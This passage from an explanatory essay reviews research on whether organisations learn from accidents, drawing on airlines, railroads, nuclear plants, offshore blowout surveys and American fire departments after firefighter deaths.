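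The check mostly failed, because an airline that had more events from a given cause did not go on to have fewer events from that cause. The exception was accidents with only one cause, such as a flight attendant hurt in turbulence because she wasn't in her seat. Haunschild and Sullivan thought regression to the mean was unlikely to explain this exception, because there was no reason for it to affect only single-cause accidents. Their argument is reasonable for this result, but it doesn't cover the rest of their findings.

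Overall, each additional event in the previous year was associated with 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 1% of the average of 4.07. This effect only just reached statistical significance. Its small size isn't surprising, because most of these events were minor. In Madsen's study of coal mines, too, a minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year.

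Variety mattered much more than number. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of causes with a standard formula:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an airline's causes that are of type i. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores 0, and one whose causes were evenly split among four types scores 1.39. Airlines with more varied recent causes had fewer events later. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 40% of the average.

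A story from one airline executive suggests why. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics who had been checking an engine warning light forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. Each accident alone had an obvious culprit, but because the two were so different, the airline had to look for something they shared. It found that the pilot and the mechanics had both been in a hurry, in a culture that treated on-time departure as a key goal. This is double-loop learning, which Argyris thought was rare, because the airline questioned the goal itself.

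The evidence that airlines learn more from events with varied causes is less clear than it looks. Airlines with more events naturally have a greater variety of causes, and the two measures were closely correlated (0.82). When the researchers added variety to the equation, the effect of the number of events fell by half and was no longer significant. It is hard to know whether airlines learn from the variety itself or whether variety is partly a proxy for the number of events. The benefit of variety also disappeared for airlines that flew many types of aircraft, including the largest carriers. Their safety improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they have departments that study other airlines' accidents, or because regulators watch them more closely.

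Haunschild and Sullivan graded the severity of events from 1 to 4, where 4 meant that somebody died. They included severity only as a control, but across all airlines, those with more severe past events had *more* events afterwards, at about 2.2 more per 100,000 departures for each step up the scale. We would expect the opposite if terrible accidents shocked organisations into reform. Probably the less safe airlines had worse accidents and went on having them, like the dangerous chemical plants in the example above. Among airlines that specialised in one or a few types of aircraft, those with more severe past events had fewer events afterwards.

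Airlines seem to learn less from near misses than from accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked whether American airlines can keep improving now that accidents are so rare. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), they found that airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines responded to a fire on board or ice on the wings, which had led to accidents before. They paid little attention when a plane rolled on the runway while it should have been stationary, because this had not yet caused an accident.

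So airlines often learned which near misses to worry about only after an accident, their own or another airline's. This fits Turner's account, in which people explain away a warning that doesn't match what they already believe. Yet Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

Whether an organisation learns more from its own accidents or from those of others also depends on how its record compares with what it expects. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of America's largest freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its "aspiration level", roughly the rate it would regard as normal or acceptable. They found that railroads far from that level benefited less from their own experience and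 more from that of other railroads. They took this to mean that a company close to its target makes small adjustments to what it already does, while one far from its target searches more widely for ideas.

Some of the improvement that the equation attributes to the railroad may be due to outsiders. In *My Accident or Yours?*, a separate chapter on freight railroads, Dahlin and Baum describe four ways a railroad can learn from failure: it can analyse its own accidents, copy what other railroads did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or come under new regulations. A negative c could reflect any of the last three. If it reflects regulation, "learning from others" may overstate the railroad's role, because the railroad could have opposed the new rule throughout.

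### Learning that appears in random numbers

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that a common form of the equation can detect learning where there is none. This regression predicts failure from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. Bennett and Snyder ran it on 1,000 simulated attempts at a task, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. Past failures still appeared to make later failures less likely, and the result was statistically significant. When they repeated the exercise with new random data, false results of this kind appeared in about half the runs, instead of the expected one in 20.

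The main reason is that, among attempts with the same number of past failures, the failure always comes last, when the number of past successes is highest. For example, the attempts with exactly two past failures start just after the second failure and end with the third, so they consist of a string of successes followed by one failure. The regression therefore associates more past successes with a higher risk of failure. But the real risk is constant, so something has to offset this effect, and past failures are the only other variable. It then associates more past failures with a lower risk, which a researcher reads as learning.

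The second reason is that the usual significance tests give "significant" results much too often when a variable is a running total of random outcomes, because such a total wanders without settling around any fixed level.

Bennett and Snyder checked whether this matters in practice using data on American liver transplants, where about 1% of patients die within a day of the operation. With the standard equation, hospitals appeared to learn from these deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as large when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones. They then tried a different equation that recorded only whether the previous patient had died. After such a death, the next patient was, if anything, about two-thirds more likely to die, though this estimate was very imprecise. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants made no clear difference.

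Bennett and Snyder list four published studies that use similar equations, including those on rocket launches, railroads and airlines. They did not reanalyse these studies, and they say the variations in each may reduce the problem. Their paper won the journal's best-paper award in 2026. The awards committee said the paper had uncovered "a fundamental methodological flaw" in a widely used method, according to Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*.

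Some of the studies are probably more vulnerable than others. The rocket-launch study looks the most affected, because Madsen and Desai used running totals of both successes and failures, and their main finding, that failures teach more than successes, is what random data would tend to produce. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the last three years, which is close to the remedy that Bennett and Snyder recommend. The railroad study used running totals, but its main result was about when railroads learn from their own accidents and when they learn from others', and there is no obvious way the flaw would produce that pattern. The coal-mine study isn't on the list, and if its 85% came from this kind of flaw, it is hard to see why the effect would disappear after five years.

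The transplant result is good evidence against quick learning from routine failures, but it leaves open whether organisations learn from disasters. A death within a day of a liver transplant is expected and often isn't anyone's mistake, so it may not shock a hospital as an explosion shocks a mine. Bennett and Snyder also looked back over only ten transplants, which took about three months because transplants at the same centre were about nine days apart on average. They would therefore miss the effect if a hospital spent a year redesigning its procedures after a death.

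### American reactors after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 led to changes across the nuclear industry. The regulator told plants to redesign their control rooms and train their operators better, and the industry set up its own inspectorate. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examined whether the plants ran more safely afterwards.

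The researchers couldn't count meltdowns, so they counted unplanned shutdowns instead. Most of these begin with a "scram", in which control rods drop rapidly into the reactor core to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram is a safety measure, but at high power it puts severe stress on the equipment, and each one is another chance for something else to fail. The sample was all 47 American plants above a minimum size that were in commercial operation before 1976. The researchers followed them until 1991, through 5,349 periods of operation.

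David and colleagues estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown while a reactor was running, adjusting for factors such as how recently the plant had refuelled. They used this measure because plants spent more time out of service after the accident, which would reduce the number of unplanned shutdowns per year even if the risk while running stayed the same.

The average risk in 1980–1985 was 80% of its level before the accident. In 1986–1991 it was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 56%. The estimated risk fell at 44 of the 47 plants that could be compared, and the fall was statistically significant at 27 of them. No plant had a statistically significant increase in risk.

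Regression to the mean can't explain this average, because it would lower the estimated risk at bad plants and raise it at good ones, leaving the average of all 47 about where it was. But it may explain part of the pattern among them. The plants that had been worst before 1979 improved most. The Palisades plant in Michigan, for example, went from 2.13 times the original average to 0.89 times. The three plants whose estimated risk rose had all been among the six best. However, the plants averaged about 30 unplanned shutdowns each in 1976–1979, so most of these "before" figures depend less on luck than a count of fatal accidents would. The figures for the best plants, which had far fewer shutdowns, are less certain.

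The reactors also show no sign of the five-year fade seen in the coal mines. Most of the improvement came after 1985, more than six years after the accident. One difference is that the nuclear industry had spent heavily on things that don't depend on people remembering the accident, such as simulators, though these still need money and instructors. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of operating plants rose by only two-thirds.

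The delay also makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the accident. Three Mile Island affected every American plant at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Operators were also gaining experience throughout the 1980s. Unplanned shutdowns cost utilities a lot of money, so managers had a good reason to prevent them even if no reactor had ever melted down.

The choice of unplanned shutdowns has an odder problem, which David and colleagues' own table reveals. The plant with the *lowest* risk before the accident, at a quarter of the average, was Three Mile Island's other reactor, which belonged to the same utility and stood next to the one that melted. Anyone who had used unplanned shutdowns to judge the safety culture at that site in 1978 would have been badly misled. (One reactor is only one reactor, and the measure could still be useful for the industry as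 a whole.)

### Would the change have come anyway?

Suppose two mines each have a fatal explosion, and each then installs better ventilation. Managers at the first mine had been planning this for three years, while nobody at the second had thought of it until the inquiry reported. If both mines end up with the same number of accidents, the regression treats them identically, because accident records don't include what managers wanted beforehand. So a negative b cannot show whether managers got the idea from the accident or already had a plan that was approved because of it.

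It does count against the most cynical possibility. If the accident was a pure pretext, the ventilation would have arrived in the same month without it. A mine's improvements would then be no more likely to come just after an explosion than at any other time, and mines that had just had one would do no better than similar mines that had not. If Madsen's 85% is even roughly right, something happened at those mines that would not otherwise have happened so soon. (There is a loophole. If a mine had become so run-down that managers were about to act, the same neglect could have caused both the explosion and the reform.)

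Cause and trigger are much harder to separate, and accident counts alone can't do it, because an effect that vanishes after five years is consistent with both. Madsen read the fading as a sign of a temporary scare. The same pattern would appear if the explosion only brought the ventilation forward by five years and other mines installed the same system later. The mine that had the explosion would be safer than the others for five years, and then the gap would close. An equation that compares mines with one another would show an effect that fades to nothing, although nobody had forgotten anything and every mine was safer than before.

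## Staff surveys before and after an accident

Unlike accident records, staff surveys show what employees thought about safety before and after an accident, as long as they answered honestly. These surveys measure safety climate rather than safety culture. At least twice, an offshore crew happened to take part in one in the months before their well blew out.

### How researchers measure climate

A climate questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "my supervisor would stop the job if I raised a safety concern", usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers average each person's answers, then average those scores across the crew or site. For *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) obtained 29 of these questionnaires, which ranged from 3 to 69 items, so two studies of "safety climate" may have asked about quite different things.

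A crew's average means little if its members disagree. One common measure of agreement is

r = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the crew's answers to a question, and σ² is the variance we would expect if everyone answered at random, which is 2 on a five-point scale. If all ten members of a crew answer 4, r is 1. If five of them answer 5 and five answer 3, the average is still 4 but r drops to 0.5. The second crew may have two supervisors who behave differently, or five people who saw an accident and five who didn't.

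Beus and colleagues expected safety climate to predict injuries better in crews whose members agree about it, because those members should behave more alike. They couldn't check this because earlier studies reported agreement inconsistently.

### Why answers change when the work doesn't

Suppose a paper mill surveys its staff in January, a worker loses a hand in March, and the mill repeats the survey in June. The average score falls from 3.9 to 3.4, although the machine guards, training and pace of work have not changed. Staff may have learned that the mill was always this dangerous and that they had been giving managers too much credit. Beus and colleagues describe injuries as signals of such danger. Grief would also lower the score. The score could instead rise without the mill becoming any safer, perhaps because managers have toured it every day since the accident, or because the angriest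 staff have resigned.

Some questionnaires add to the problem by asking how risky the job is. That isn't part of climate, since a firefighter can think that fires are dangerous and that the department is excellent. Four judges checked the 29 questionnaires for stray items, and half of the questionnaires with any stray items had some about job risk. The link between past injuries and climate scores was stronger in questionnaires with more such items, although Beus and colleagues had expected them to weaken it. This makes sense, because someone whose colleague has just been hurt will probably rate the job as riskier whatever the managers do.

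The timing of the first survey can also mislead. If the mill had skipped the January survey, its first score would have been 3.4. If the shock then wore off and the score returned to 3.9 two years later, managers would report an improvement of half a point, even though staff opinion had only returned to where it was before the accident. This is similar to regression to the mean in accident numbers.

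### Whether injuries or opinions come first

Many researchers assumed that a good safety climate prevents injuries, but measured the climate after the injuries had happened. Beus and colleagues pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and analysed them separately by which was measured first, injuries or climate. In ten studies that counted injuries first and measured the group's climate later, the correlation was −0.29 (combined sample of 251). In eleven studies that measured climate first, it was −0.24 (combined sample of 448). In both sets, groups with more injuries tended to have worse climates.

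In the data from Beus and colleagues, injuries predicted later climate slightly better (a correlation of −0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24), but they call the difference very small, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. If climate had no connection with later injuries, about 50 of every 100 groups with a worse climate than average would go on to have more injuries than average. A correlation of −0.24 raises that to about 58, and −0.29 would raise it to about 59. These figures are rough because they assume bell-shaped data, which injury counts are not. Sharon Clarke's earlier meta-analysis, from 2006, found the opposite pattern, with a stronger correlation when climate came first (−0.33) than when injuries did (−0.22), though she mixed individual opinions with group averages.

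Neither correlation shows that one thing causes the other. If one sawmill crew had modern saws and another had old ones that jam, the crew with the old saws would have had more injuries last year, would give managers a lower score this year, and would have more injuries next year. The difference in saws alone would produce both correlations, at about the same size, even if injuries and opinions had no effect on each other. The studies also compared groups with one another, so they don't measure how far one crew's climate moves after somebody is hurt. Beus and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

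Crews with recent injuries reported a worse safety climate than other crews. This is only weak evidence against the idea that injuries regularly shock managers into taking safety seriously, because the climate in those crews may have been even worse before the injuries, and these were ordinary workplace injuries, not disasters.

### Surveys before two blowouts

On 28 November 2004, Statoil (now Equinor), the operator of the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A, lost control of a damaged well there, according to the company history site Equinor Industriminne. Gas surrounded the platform but didn't ignite. Most of the staff left by helicopter, while about 35 stayed and eventually stopped the blowout by pumping in drilling mud. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) report that the remaining crew broke several safety regulations in the process. Their conduct would rate poorly on a questionnaire that asks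 whether people always follow the rules.

Researchers surveyed safety culture on Snorre A in 2003, before the blowout. Stian Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the survey with two investigations of the blowout to test how well such surveys predict trouble. The comparison is slightly biased against the survey, because investigators who know that a platform was nearly lost will look for a bad culture and usually find one.

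Statoil's own analysis, summarised by Equinor (2005), found that the Snorre organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, and that reorganisations had left people unclear about their responsibilities. It also found that expertise in and understanding of risky operations were not good enough.

Staff who trusted a questionnaire could have reported that nobody welcomed their objections, but they could hardly have reported that they misunderstood the risks. People who underestimate a danger will sincerely report that it is under control.

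A survey on the Deepwater Horizon illustrates this problem. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. About five weeks earlier, two inspectors from Lloyd's Register had spent several days aboard, running focus groups and interviewing at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites The New York Times. The rig's owner, Transocean, had ordered a review of its North American division after four fatal incidents, so the survey followed earlier accidents as well as preceding the explosion.

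The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that the reviewers judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management and thought its safety culture "robust". Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the problem could be fixed on the rig. However, workers felt they had little influence over the division or head office. The crew answered before the explosion, but the summary report is dated 2 July 2010, so whoever finished it knew about the accident.

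Newspapers described the same survey very differently. The Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reported that workers "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig". Safety News Alert's *Report on BP spill* reported that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Both descriptions can be accurate, since someone may be willing to speak up and still believe that colleagues are afraid to, and it is easier to admit a colleague's fear than one's own. But someone could have used the same answers to argue that the culture was good or that it was bad.

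The Chemical Safety Board also explains how the crew could feel safe on a rig that was about to explode. They may have been right about most of what they could see, but they judged safety by the rate of injuries that kept people off work, which is a poor guide to whether a well is under control. They also thought Transocean's procedure for planning risky tasks was sound, although the Board found that people had not properly carried out the company's planning and risk management at this well.

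In the year before the blowout, Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected four other Transocean rigs in the North Sea. It praised their training and communication but reported a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. These rigs had different managers, so the two reviews don't contradict each other. But staff who work in such a culture have good reason to be careful about what they say in a survey.

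### Whether surveys only measure mood

Climate surveys may measure mood or loyalty to the boss rather than safety. A crew that likes its supervisor might rate him highly on safety, and a crew in the middle of a pay dispute might rate him poorly. This possibility was hard to rule out in 2004, when Cooper and Phillips wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence of a link between climate and actual safety performance.

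The evidence has improved since then. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, cite several meta-analyses in which safety climate robustly predicts safety outcomes, but add that researchers know much less about what produces a good climate. One of these meta-analyses, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), found that accidents and injuries were more strongly associated with group climate than with any other factor it examined. But it didn't separate studies that measured climate before the accidents and injuries from those that measured it afterwards.

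The eleven studies that measured climate before injuries occurred are therefore better evidence that survey answers reflect more than mood. Staff's views of how committed managers are to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and were the only part of climate that predicted them consistently across studies. Mood alone shouldn't predict later injuries unless unhappy crews are also less careful, which is possible, but in that case mood would be worth measuring too.

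This reply is much stronger for ordinary injuries than for serious ones. Only two of the eleven studies looked solely at injuries that needed more than first aid. Their combined sample was 50, which is too small for the correlation of −0.08 to show anything. Blowouts are too rare for anyone to correlate them with questionnaire results.

Beus and colleagues also found that the longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, the less well the survey predicted them. The average study counted injuries for only about nine months. By that standard, the Snorre A survey was already old when the well blew out at least eleven months later.

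Injury records are also a flawed test. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. A site where people are afraid to report injuries may therefore have an excellent record. Differences in reporting may also affect studies of ladder assessments, which rate an organisation's cultural maturity on a series of rising levels. In *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) found that higher ratings went with worse outcomes. This could be partly because people in better cultures report more of what goes wrong, which would make those cultures look more dangerous than they are.

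### Evidence that a culture had changed

Surveys can show that an accident changed a culture only if staff answered the same questions before it. In practice, this requires an organisation that routinely surveys all its sites, because nobody knows which one will have an accident. Researchers also need survey results from similar sites that had no accident, since scores may be rising everywhere. The surveys should continue for at least five years after the accident, because the benefit of a fatal accident had disappeared by then in the coal mines Madsen studied.

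Suppose the paper mill scores 3.9 before its accident, 3.4 three months afterwards, 4.3 after two years and 4.2 after five, while the company's other mills stay near 3.9. The manager who led the response has left, crews still agree with one another, and scores on the questions that used to get the worst answers have improved as much as the rest. That would be good evidence that staff see a lasting difference. Somebody would still have to compare their answers with their behaviour, for example by counting how often crews stop a job because of a safety concern. Written comments from the first survey might also show that staff had been asking for the reform before anybody was hurt.

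Evidence this complete seems to be extremely rare. Even *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), which studied industrial process failures instead of personal injuries, looked at the relationship over only one year.

Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes an assessment of Norway's national rail administration in 2010 and a follow-up in 2011. The administration had worked hard on improvements, but Rolfsen thought these suffered from much the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to fix. The interview findings also differed from the questionnaire results, and Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough.

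The country's petroleum regulator repeats a survey of oil and gas workers every two years, so a "before" survey already exists when an accident happens. *Safety compliance and safety climate* (2017) used four rounds of the survey to find out what makes workers follow safety rules, but did not track a site through an accident and its aftermath.

Staff on Snorre A completed a survey before its blowout, but a later study of what Statoil changed there relied on interviews, according to the catalogue of the Norwegian research-data agency Sikt. The Deepwater Horizon sank, so nobody could survey its crew on board again.

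## Case studies of fire services after a firefighter's death

Surveys rarely record what staff thought before a fatal accident, so researchers studying what a death changed often choose one organisation and ask its members to look back. Several researchers have done this with American fire departments. Their studies show who pushed for a reform and who resisted it, which can't be learned from the number of accidents. But they rely on memory, mostly that of people who stayed in the department.

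### An Illinois department with a new chief

Brauer studied an Illinois fire department that lost a firefighter in 2011. The firefighter was ordered to move away from a damaged masonry building but tried to retrieve a ladder leaning against it, and died when the building collapsed, according to *Changing Fire Dept. Culture Isn't Always Easy*, Firehouse's article on a 2017 talk by Brauer.

Brauer interviewed firefighters and officers, read reports and news coverage, and compared the department in 2010 with how it was in 2015. He counted 28 changes and sorted them into seven groups. One change was in how officers were chosen. Before the death, they were the people who had lasted longest, whatever their qualifications. The department also put more effort into training, and its insurance rating improved from Class 7 to Class 4 (Class 1 is the best).

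He attributes most of this to new leaders. A new chief took over in 2010, the year before the death, and change was already under way when the firefighter died. Many members had known that the department needed to change, but not how to change it. If he is right, the death prompted some of the reforms and was perhaps a pretext for others.

However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the chief from the effect of the death. Brauer's "before" year is the year the chief took over, so both events fall within the five years he compared. The most useful evidence would be the start date of each of the 28 changes. Any change that began before the building collapsed can't have been caused by the death. If only a few began before then, the chief may not have been able to carry out most of his plans without the death.

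People can exaggerate a death's importance when they look back on it, but firefighters also have reason to be generous about a chief they work for. One officer told Brauer that the death felt as if someone had yanked the tablecloth from under a place setting. If people who felt that way still gave the new leaders most of the credit, their view deserves more weight than the chief's own.

The reforms only loosely address the cause of death. Better officers and more training could make crews more likely to obey an order to keep clear of a wall. But the insurance rating depends on water supply, dispatch and training, so a department could reach Class 4 and still have firefighters who go back for ladders. Brauer told his audience that a department can change its culture, but that changing people's core values is nearly impossible. He also questioned whether departments should reward firefighters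 who run into a burning building without protective gear to save someone, as they often do.

Brauer describes the changes as sustained, but he looked only four years after the death. In the coal mines that Madsen studied, the safety benefit that followed a fatal accident took about five years to disappear. The London Fire Brigade fought the deadly fires at Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower almost eight years apart.

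### Charleston after nine deaths

On 18 June 2007, nine firefighters died in a fire at the Sofa Super Store in Charleston, South Carolina. Charleston's reforming chief came from outside the department more than a year after the fire, whereas the Illinois department already had its reforming chief when its firefighter died.

The fire chief, Rusty Thomas, told the local press within days that the city wouldn't fight fires any differently, according to the Charleston City Paper. The mayor, Joe Riley, hired an independent review team, which recommended more than 200 changes. Thomas became an enthusiastic supporter of the changes, but he came under growing scrutiny. In May 2008 he announced over the department's radio that he was resigning, as Firehouse's *Charleston, S.C. Fire Chief Rusty Thomas Resigns* (2008) reported. Riley replaced him that September with Tom Carr, the fire chief of Montgomery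 County, Maryland.

This was a sharper break than most changes of chief. The Charleston Fire Department's own list shows only two chiefs between 1967 and 2008. *3 Years Out* (Devone-Pacheco, 2010) reports that the review team also recommended several new senior posts, and that more outsiders filled them. John Tippett came from Carr's old department to run operations, and James Ghi came from Fairfax County, Virginia, to run training. Fire departments traditionally promote only from within, so the people in charge have usually learned the job in the culture they would need to change. One Charleston battalion chief said that before 2007 the department had never sought any outside training.

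Firehouse's *Progress Pushes Charleston Firefighters after Tragedy* (2017) gives figures for the department ten years apart:

| | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (not adjusted for inflation) | $14.9 million | $31.6 million |
| Members | 260 | 354 |
| Firefighters on each engine | 3 | 4 |
| Engines sent to a building fire | 2 | 4 |
| Initial training for recruits | 2 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Training hours for existing staff | 56,795 | 123,040 (in 2016) |

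The department used to send eight or nine firefighters and one battalion chief to a building fire. By 2017 it sent at least 20 firefighters, plus a heavy rescue crew and three battalion chiefs, and one of the engine crews stood by solely to rescue other firefighters. Annual training rose from roughly 220 hours per member to 350.

According to the officers, working habits changed too. Commanders used to walk around the scene, but after the fire they began to run it from inside a vehicle, where they could hear the radio, with a second chief beside them keeping track of every crew. An observer could check for this change on an ordinary night, but nearly all the published accounts come from people who carried out the reforms. Tippett wrote the International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Charleston Fire Department* (2012) and is a main source for the 2010 and 2017 articles.

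Most of the ideas were older than the fire. For instance, the two basic national courses that all firefighters had to complete existed long before the city required them. The department's history says that it "reinstated" its fire marshal division in 2010, and Tippett's list includes the "reactivation" of a technical rescue team, which means the city had once had both and given them up.

The old leadership seems to have blocked much of the rest. "They didn't want you to know more, they kept you under their thumb," one battalion chief told Firehouse. The president of the firefighters' union told Devone-Pacheco that the previous administration hadn't acknowledged the union at all, whereas Carr's consulted it on new procedures, though the union still had no contract. People who did well under the new leadership may exaggerate how bad the old one was. But if they are even roughly right, the fire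 led to changes that the old leadership had refused to make, so it deserves more credit for the reforms that followed than the death in Illinois does.

Charleston also shows why it can be a mistake to ask whether an accident or a new leader changed a department, since the accident may have led to the new leader's appointment. The fire brought scrutiny under which the old chief left, and the mayor then hired Carr to carry out the reviewers' plan. Carr deserves credit for the improvements, but so does the process that the fire set off. The question is fair in Illinois because the chief came before the accident.

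Some of the reforms had little to do with the Sofa Super Store. The review team's first report covered the whole department "top to bottom" and left the fire itself for later. More crews, tighter command and a wider water-supply hose (5 inches instead of 2½, with four times the cross-section) would plainly help at a large shop fire, but Tippett's list of improvements also includes a marine division for the port and a hazardous-materials team that helps the sheriff decontaminate after raids on methamphetamine labs. These may be excellent ideas, but it looks as if the department already wanted them and lacked the money.

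Most of the reforms seem not to have depended on Carr, who left in 2012. Crews of four were still the rule in 2017, and initial training had grown from 22 weeks in 2012 to 26. The department earned the top insurance rating and international accreditation in 2015. This is the best evidence of lasting reform in any of these departments, although it is stronger for resources than for culture. The leadership also never changed completely, because Tippett was there from 2009 onwards. Carr's successor, Karen Brack, resigned in 2017 and said that the department had morale and pay problems, according to FireRescue1's *Outgoing Charleston fire chief*.

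The reform also met opposition. In Firehouse's *"We've Always Done it This Way," But That Doesn't Mean It's Right*, David Griffin, who was on the first engine to reach the fire, describes how Carr built a coalition of supporters at every rank and let committees of ordinary firefighters make real decisions. A second coalition formed against Carr, and Griffin admits that he belonged to it "due to my own ignorance."

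*In Honor of The Charleston 9*, Griffin's later study of the department, surveyed 27 firefighters who had been at the fire and still worked for the department in 2013. Griffin gave them a 55-item questionnaire about organisational learning, interviewed five of them, and examined policies, memos and press articles. He put the words "Do you believe since June 18, 2007" in front of every question, which makes the answers hard to interpret. A firefighter who gives 5 out of 6 for "people openly discuss mistakes" could mean that they do it often, or that they do it more often than they used to. The study had no survey from before the fire for comparison, and its sample excluded anyone who had left in disgust.

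His staffing figures may be more informative than the questionnaire. Of the 246 people who belonged to the department before the fire, 140 were still there in 2013. The department then had 318 employees, so more than half had joined since the fire. Madsen suspected that turnover caused the lessons of accidents to be lost in coal mines, but in Charleston it probably helped the reforms. Turnover can spread or erase a reform, depending on what new members learn when they arrive. Long-serving Charleston firefighters had to unlearn old habits, whereas recruits started with months of training in the new methods and a visit to the site of the fire.

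### Fresno, Prince George's County and Baltimore

Departments that reform successfully have good reason to publish an account of it, unlike those that commemorate the death but change nothing. The well-documented cases are therefore likely to suggest better outcomes than usually follow a firefighter's death.

Fresno, California, is a useful case because nobody died. In 2015 Captain Pete Dern fell through the roof of a burning house and suffered third-degree burns over 70% of his body before his colleagues pulled him out. According to FireRescue1, the department was unusually direct in its own report, naming its "culture of safety" as the factor most in need of change. Dern has not been able to return to duty, but he still talks about what happened.

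The same article praises Prince George's County, Maryland, for starting improvements immediately after an incident there, and Baltimore for having begun to do the same. Its author writes as one of those involved in Prince George's County. A quick start is good for crews who would otherwise work with a known hazard. But it is very weak evidence of whether a reform will last, and it may favour whatever plan is ready, as with the imaginary chief and his safety officers. Fresno's diagnosis has a similar limit, because a department can correctly identify its culture as the problem and then fail to change it.

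### Investigations that look for blame

Departments learn about a death mainly through an investigation, so how investigators work affects what anyone can reform. Wildland firefighters have long argued about this. After the South Canyon fire killed 14 firefighters in Colorado in 1994, federal agencies commissioned a study of wildland firefighting culture.

The US Forest Service later changed how it investigated accidents. In *The Transformation of Accident Investigation From Finding Cause to Sensemaking*, Pupulidy writes that its old method unintentionally created "second victims", by which he means workers whom an investigation blamed for the accident or cited as its cause. "Sensemaking" roughly means working out how the situation looked to the people in it and why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

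Suppose a crew leader takes a short route through dry brush and a firefighter dies. An investigator looking for a cause can stop at the leader's decision, but making sense of that decision requires finding out what the leader could see, what reports had come over the radio, and whether crews took that route every week without trouble. If the route was a habit among crews, blaming one leader would not change it.

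This looks like double-loop learning, because the agency questioned what an investigation is for instead of just telling investigators to be more thorough. It also addresses one of Sagan's worries, that people who fear for their careers will hide what they know. This doesn't show that it made firefighting safer. Pupulidy notes that the head of the Forest Service had committed to a "zero fatality organization" and that people believed the response to accidents would play a significant part in reaching that goal. That belief is reasonable, but crews may work no differently after a death even if the report on it is gentler.

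There is also a case for some blame. When the government later asked for views on how to investigate firefighters' deaths, one respondent wrote that "we are failing to hold ourselves accountable" for shortfalls in training and tactics. Investigators who explain everyone's decisions sympathetically may excuse a chief who refused to pay for training.

### What 750 investigations found

The main source of evidence on these deaths in the United States is the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research institute. It has investigated line-of-duty deaths since 1998 and completed more than 750 investigations, according to Haas, Robinson and colleagues, in *Considering human factors during firefighter fatality investigations* (2026). It typically recommends practical measures: commanders should keep reassessing the fire, crews should stay together, and a rescue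 team should be in place before anyone goes inside.

Kunadharaju, Smith and DeJoy analysed 189 of these reports, from 2004 to 2009, to look for deeper causes. They described "a cultural paradigm of firefighting", as Brauer explains in *The Fire and Emergency Services Culture*. Departments work with too few people and too little equipment, leave some roles unfilled, skip steps and safeguards, and rely on heroic individual effort to compensate. This often works, which is why it persists. The researchers thought it came more from tradition than from conscious choice.

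The description fits Charleston before 2007 rather well, since its department was used to sending as few resources as possible to a fire. But the analysis has two weaknesses as evidence about culture in general. It covers only failures, as does Taylor and colleagues' review of major disasters. The investigators had also seldom studied culture, so the researchers had to infer it from what happened at the fire. If no rescue team was standing by, for example, the reason may be a tradition of making do, or that the town could afford only six firefighters.

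Haas and colleagues, several of whom work at NIOSH, confirm that references to a department's culture have been "largely absent" from the agency's reports on traumatic deaths. An earlier round of public comments included the complaint that the reports ignored culture and leadership, and NIOSH replied that it understood the value of assessing them, according to FireRescue1. Haas and colleagues say one difficulty was assessing them without assigning blame.

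In 2024 NIOSH asked the public which "human factors", such as tiredness or leadership, its investigators should consider. It received 33 useful responses, 14 of them from people who worked at fire departments. Haas and colleagues sorted the comments into five themes. Department culture came up most often, with 60 mentions, ahead of workers' health and well-being with 54.

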